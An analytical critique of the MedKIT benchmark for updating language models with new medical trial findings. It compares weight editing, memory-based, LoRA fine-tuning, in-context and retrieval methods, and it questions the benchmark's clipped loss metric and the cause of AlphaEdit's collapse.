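GPT-4o grades the last three from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1. On a sample of 100 open comparisons and recommendations, its grades agreed with the average of two clinicians' grades about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Unlike the usual locality probe, this one scores whether the answer is right rather than whether it has stayed the same, so locality can improve.

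Before any update, the models answered 35% of the original questions correctly, 41% of the reworded ones and 40% of the reversed ones. These scores are not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A method can therefore gain at most about 65 points on the original questions.

The reversed question can show whether a model learned more than a label. A model that had only learned to attach "inferior" to this pair of treatments would get it wrong. Across the full benchmark, a model that learned only labels would get the reversed question right only when the answer is "no difference", which is the case for 43% of comparisons, so it would gain only about 3 points.

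### What each method gained and lost

AlphaEdit and MEMIT edit the model's weights directly. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory. GRACE replaces one layer's output when an input resembles a stored edit. WISE and MEMOIR store edits in a side memory, and a learned router or gate controls when the model uses it.

Three methods continue to fine-tune LoRA adapters from one week to the next. LoRA-Merge merges them without constraints, O-LoRA keeps successive updates at right angles to each other, and SEEKR replays examples from a store of up to 200. IKE puts demonstrations from past edits in the prompt. The remaining three retrieve abstracts of medical papers. BM25 matches words, dense retrieval compares vectors, and agentic retrieval lets the model write and refine its own search.

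The researchers tested each method on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and medical versions of the Gemma and Llama models. They measured general ability with *CapTrack*, leaving out its long-context tests. The table averages the results over the five models. The first three columns show gains in percentage points, and the others show relative losses:

| Method | Original | Reworded | Reversed | CAN loss | WILL loss | HOW loss |
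|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | 78.7% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | 35.5% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | 10.2% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| LoRA-Merge | +51 | +39 | +20 | 5.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
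| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| BM25 retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| Dense retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |

Agentic retrieval did about as poorly as the other two retrieval methods. *MedKIT* states in its text that fine-tuning produced an average gain of 49 points on the original question and 36 on rewordings, but the paper's results for each model average 59 and 47.

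AlphaEdit removed more than three quarters of the models' latent competence and left them worse at answering questions about the facts it was supposed to insert. Both direct edits also lowered the score for open comparisons by 59 points, from an average of 67 out of 100. No method raised the score on either kind of open question by more than about a point on average.

The locality scores fell by 38 points with AlphaEdit and 27 with MEMIT. With fine-tuning they fell by 4 to 6 points, which the researchers describe as mild degradation, but almost all of this comes from the medical version of Llama, which lost 21 to 31 points. None of the other four models lost more than 1.4. The medical Llama also lost 9 to 22 points on open comparisons. Training on one-word labels may have made it worse at writing longer answers, in which case its low locality score isn't evidence that it forgot neighbouring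 facts.

Methods also differ in how long the updated model takes to answer. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR change the computation in a way that vLLM, a fast program for running language models, doesn't support. With these methods, models took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer all the questions about one update, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for methods that could use vLLM. The Gemma models were slow with every method because of a separate software problem. A faster implementation could shorten these delays, so they aren't inherent to adding a memory. WISE also took over 100 seconds to insert each update in some runs.

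### How the ranking depends on the definition of success

IKE gains 51 points on the original question, as many as LoRA-Merge, and its loss is assumed to be zero. But neither IKE nor GRACE gains anything on reworded questions. In the drosket example, a model updated with either method could answer "What is a drosket?" but not "Describe a drosket". MEMOIR keeps most of its gain when the wording changes, but only 14 points when the order of the treatments changes, compared with 27 for SEEKR.

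The researchers suggest that the lookup in GRACE and IKE responds only to the original wording or fails to find the right entry. This can't fully explain why BM25 retrieval also gained nothing on reworded questions. Its three retrieved abstracts included the right one for 40% of original questions and 49% of reworded ones. When the researchers supplied the right abstract directly, accuracy rose by 28 and 19 points respectively. If wrong abstracts made no difference, one would expect:

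gain on original questions ≈ 0.40 × 28 ≈ 11 points

gain on reworded questions ≈ 0.49 × 19 ≈ 9 points

The actual changes were +11 points and −1 point. Qwen's accuracy on reversed questions changed by 0.0 points with IKE, BM25 and dense retrieval, although adding text to a prompt usually changes at least a few answers. Perhaps wrong abstracts cancelled the benefit of right ones and Qwen kept giving a default label, but the text may also have failed to reach the models on some questions. It would be worth checking the prompts before concluding that these methods can't handle rewording.

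Better retrieval could change the ranking. With the correct comparison stated in the prompt, the models gained 60 points on original questions, 53 on reworded ones, 20 on open comparisons and 34 on recommendations. The last figure may be inflated, since the added text names the two treatments and the question doesn't. Even so, stating the fact in the prompt worked at least as well as the best fine-tuning on reworded questions, and far better on open ones. This helps reconcile *MedKIT* with *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, where a simple retrieval method beat every weight edit. A retrieval system has to find the right text, which is unusually hard in a collection of similar cancer trials.

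A method's success also depends on when it is tested. The gains in the table come from testing each batch right after its insertion. The researchers also kept a sample of earlier updates and retested it after every second batch, using only questions with fixed answer options. In these retests, SEEKR scored 30 points above the unmodified model, O-LoRA 21, MEMOIR 17, LoRA-Merge 16, GRACE 13 and IKE only 2. These figures may matter more than the immediate gains to a developer who keeps adding facts.

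A smaller experiment with four of the methods used WikiBigEdit, a collection of facts from successive versions of Wikidata. Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, the results were:

| Method | Original | Reworded | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +75.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMOIR | +52.2 | +38.1 | −2.2 |
| SEEKR | +41.9 | +20.2 | −0.9 |
| MEMIT | +38.1 | +22.8 | −1.9 |

Here MEMOIR gained clearly more than SEEKR, and even MEMIT gained slightly more than SEEKR on reworded questions. SEEKR's lead on the medical updates may therefore not carry over to other facts.

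### Comparing losses at equal success

In a matched comparison, researchers tune every method to the same level of success before comparing the losses, so that no method looks harmless merely because it inserted little. They could, for instance, vary each method's learning rate or number of training steps until it gains 40 points on reworded questions, then test general ability. For a similar reason, *CapTrack* chose learning rates that gave instruction tuning and preference optimisation comparable results in the target domain.

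For each method, *MedKIT* uses the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the original question while keeping the average locality score above 0.4. The methods therefore ended at very different levels of success, so the comparison isn't matched. On reworded questions, MEMOIR, O-LoRA and SEEKR each gained 50 or 51 points, and their losses in latent competence were 4.6%, 5.1% and 3.5%. On reversed questions, however, MEMOIR gained only about half as much as the other two.

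When methods can't be matched, we can still rule out any method that another dominates. Method A dominates method B if A inserts concepts at least as well, causes no more loss of ability, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The methods that no other method dominates form the efficient set, or Pareto frontier. Choosing among them means deciding how much loss of ability to accept for better insertion.

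If success is measured on the original question and loss is measured in latent competence, the efficient set is IKE and SEEKR. SEEKR gains 13 points more than IKE, with a loss of 3.5%. On reworded questions IKE gains nothing, so the efficient set among methods that insert anything is SEEKR and MEMOIR, though MEMOIR's success is only 0.2 points higher. On reversed questions SEEKR dominates every other method that makes a real gain. If loss is instead measured as the change in default behaviour (WILL), MEMOIR dominates SEEKR on reworded questions.

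Nobody measured whether IKE's demonstrations lower latent competence. If they lowered it by more than 3.5%, SEEKR would dominate IKE, and IKE would no longer belong in the first set.

### Why a harmless method can show a loss

The researchers calculated each ability loss by setting every improvement to zero, keeping every decline, and then averaging. The average loss therefore can't be negative, and random variation doesn't cancel out.

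Suppose a method does no harm, so that its measured change X on a test is only noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The expected loss after clipping is:

E[max(−X, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Positive noise, which occurs half the time, counts as zero, while negative noise counts in full. Averaging over more tests or models therefore makes the figure steadier but doesn't bring it closer to zero. The researchers don't report this bias, which is inferred from their published procedure.

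Its size depends on the number of questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test correctly and 10% of its answers flip, with gains and losses equally likely. With 500 questions, the measured relative change has a standard deviation of about 2.4%, so a harmless method would show an average loss of 0.9%. With 100 questions, the average loss would be 2.1%. The researchers tested GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR on a smaller sample of *CapTrack* to save time, and acknowledge that these estimates are noisier. Because of the clipping, the extra noise also makes the losses look larger.

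Clipping hardly affects large losses. If the true loss equals σ, clipping raises the expected figure only to 1.08σ, and for a loss several times σ the bias nearly disappears. AlphaEdit's 78.7% and MEMIT's 35.5% therefore can't be caused by the scoring. But clipping also hides improvements, so a method that raised one score by 6% and lowered another by 6% would show an average loss of 3%.

GRACE gives a rough idea of how large the bias may be. It hardly changed the answers to reworded questions, and on WikiBigEdit it changed only the score for the original question. If a rewording of the edited question doesn't trigger a stored edit, a programming task is even less likely to. The models with GRACE probably behaved almost exactly like the unedited ones on most general tests, so much of the 3.6% loss could be noise. Noise alone would produce a loss that large only if σ were about 9%, which corresponds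 to just 34 questions per test in the example above. Whether that is realistic depends on how small the sample was.

Fine-tuned models lost 3.5% to 5.3% of their latent competence on the larger sample. Noise should inflate the figures less there, so some of that loss is probably real. But each experiment used a single random seed, which leaves unknown how much the losses would vary if the training were repeated. The difference between SEEKR's 3.5% and O-LoRA's 5.1%, for example, may be due to chance.

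The zeros for IKE and retrieval don't have this bias, because the researchers entered them without running the tests. If they had run the tests, even a harmless version would have shown some loss. Retrieval could also cause a real loss, since BM25 and dense retrieval would put up to three medical abstracts in front of a mathematics problem. The table therefore compares measured losses that are probably too high with assumed losses that may be too low. One could correct this by running the unmodified models through the same procedure a second time and subtracting any apparent loss. Reporting the average change without clipping, as *CapTrack* did, would be simpler.

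### Why AlphaEdit collapsed

AlphaEdit did more damage than MEMIT, even though it uses a projection meant to protect existing knowledge. The number of facts alone probably doesn't explain this. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the original code and inserted 2,000 false statements from COUNTERFACT into Llama3-8B in batches of 100, with a 99% success rate. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined only after about 5,000, far more than the 283 medical updates.

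The number of batches might matter more. If the longer runs also used batches of 100, then 5,000 edits took 50 batches, close to the 48 in the medical experiment. Each batch changes the weights, and the protection is imperfect because AlphaEdit estimates the directions to avoid from a limited sample of facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this leakage builds up over successive edits. Inserting all 283 updates in one batch would test this explanation. The researchers did compare weekly batches with 98 daily ones, and direct edits were unstable in both.

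Tuning is another plausible cause. If the threshold for AlphaEdit's projection blocks too few directions, only a general penalty on large updates protects the model's performance on ordinary text, and AlphaEdit could do more harm than MEMIT. For Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit failed the locality requirement even during tuning, but the researchers kept it in the comparison. They tuned only the three general models and copied the settings to the two medical ones. The copied settings may have made the medical results worse, but they can't explain the failure in the general models.

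The medical updates may be unusually hard for direct edits. They all use nearly the same question, have only three possible answers, and often concern the same cancers. The corrections may therefore point in similar directions and add up instead of partly cancelling. The WikiBigEdit results fit this explanation. On the same two models, MEMIT lowered locality by an average of 30 points with the medical updates but by only 1.9 points with the more varied Wikidata facts.

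This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 30-point average combines a 56-point loss in Llama with a 4-point loss in Qwen. The two tests also score locality differently. WikiBigEdit checks whether an answer contains the right words, whereas GPT-4o grades a longer answer in the medical test. A model that could no longer write a coherent comparison would lose many points on the medical test even if it retained the facts.

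In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, AlphaEdit's results depended heavily on the dataset. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the share of correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on COUNTERFACT, but the corresponding score on ZsRE rose slightly, from 31.9% to 32.9%. COUNTERFACT's test questions are deliberately close to the edited facts. Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven in newer model families, and that large-scale editing made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

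The collapse therefore seems most likely to have come from poorly suited settings combined with many similar updates, rather than from a fixed limit of a few hundred facts. The WikiBigEdit experiment can't confirm this, because it included MEMIT but not AlphaEdit. Running AlphaEdit on the WikiBigEdit facts with the same code, and on the medical updates with a range of thresholds, would separate the two causes.
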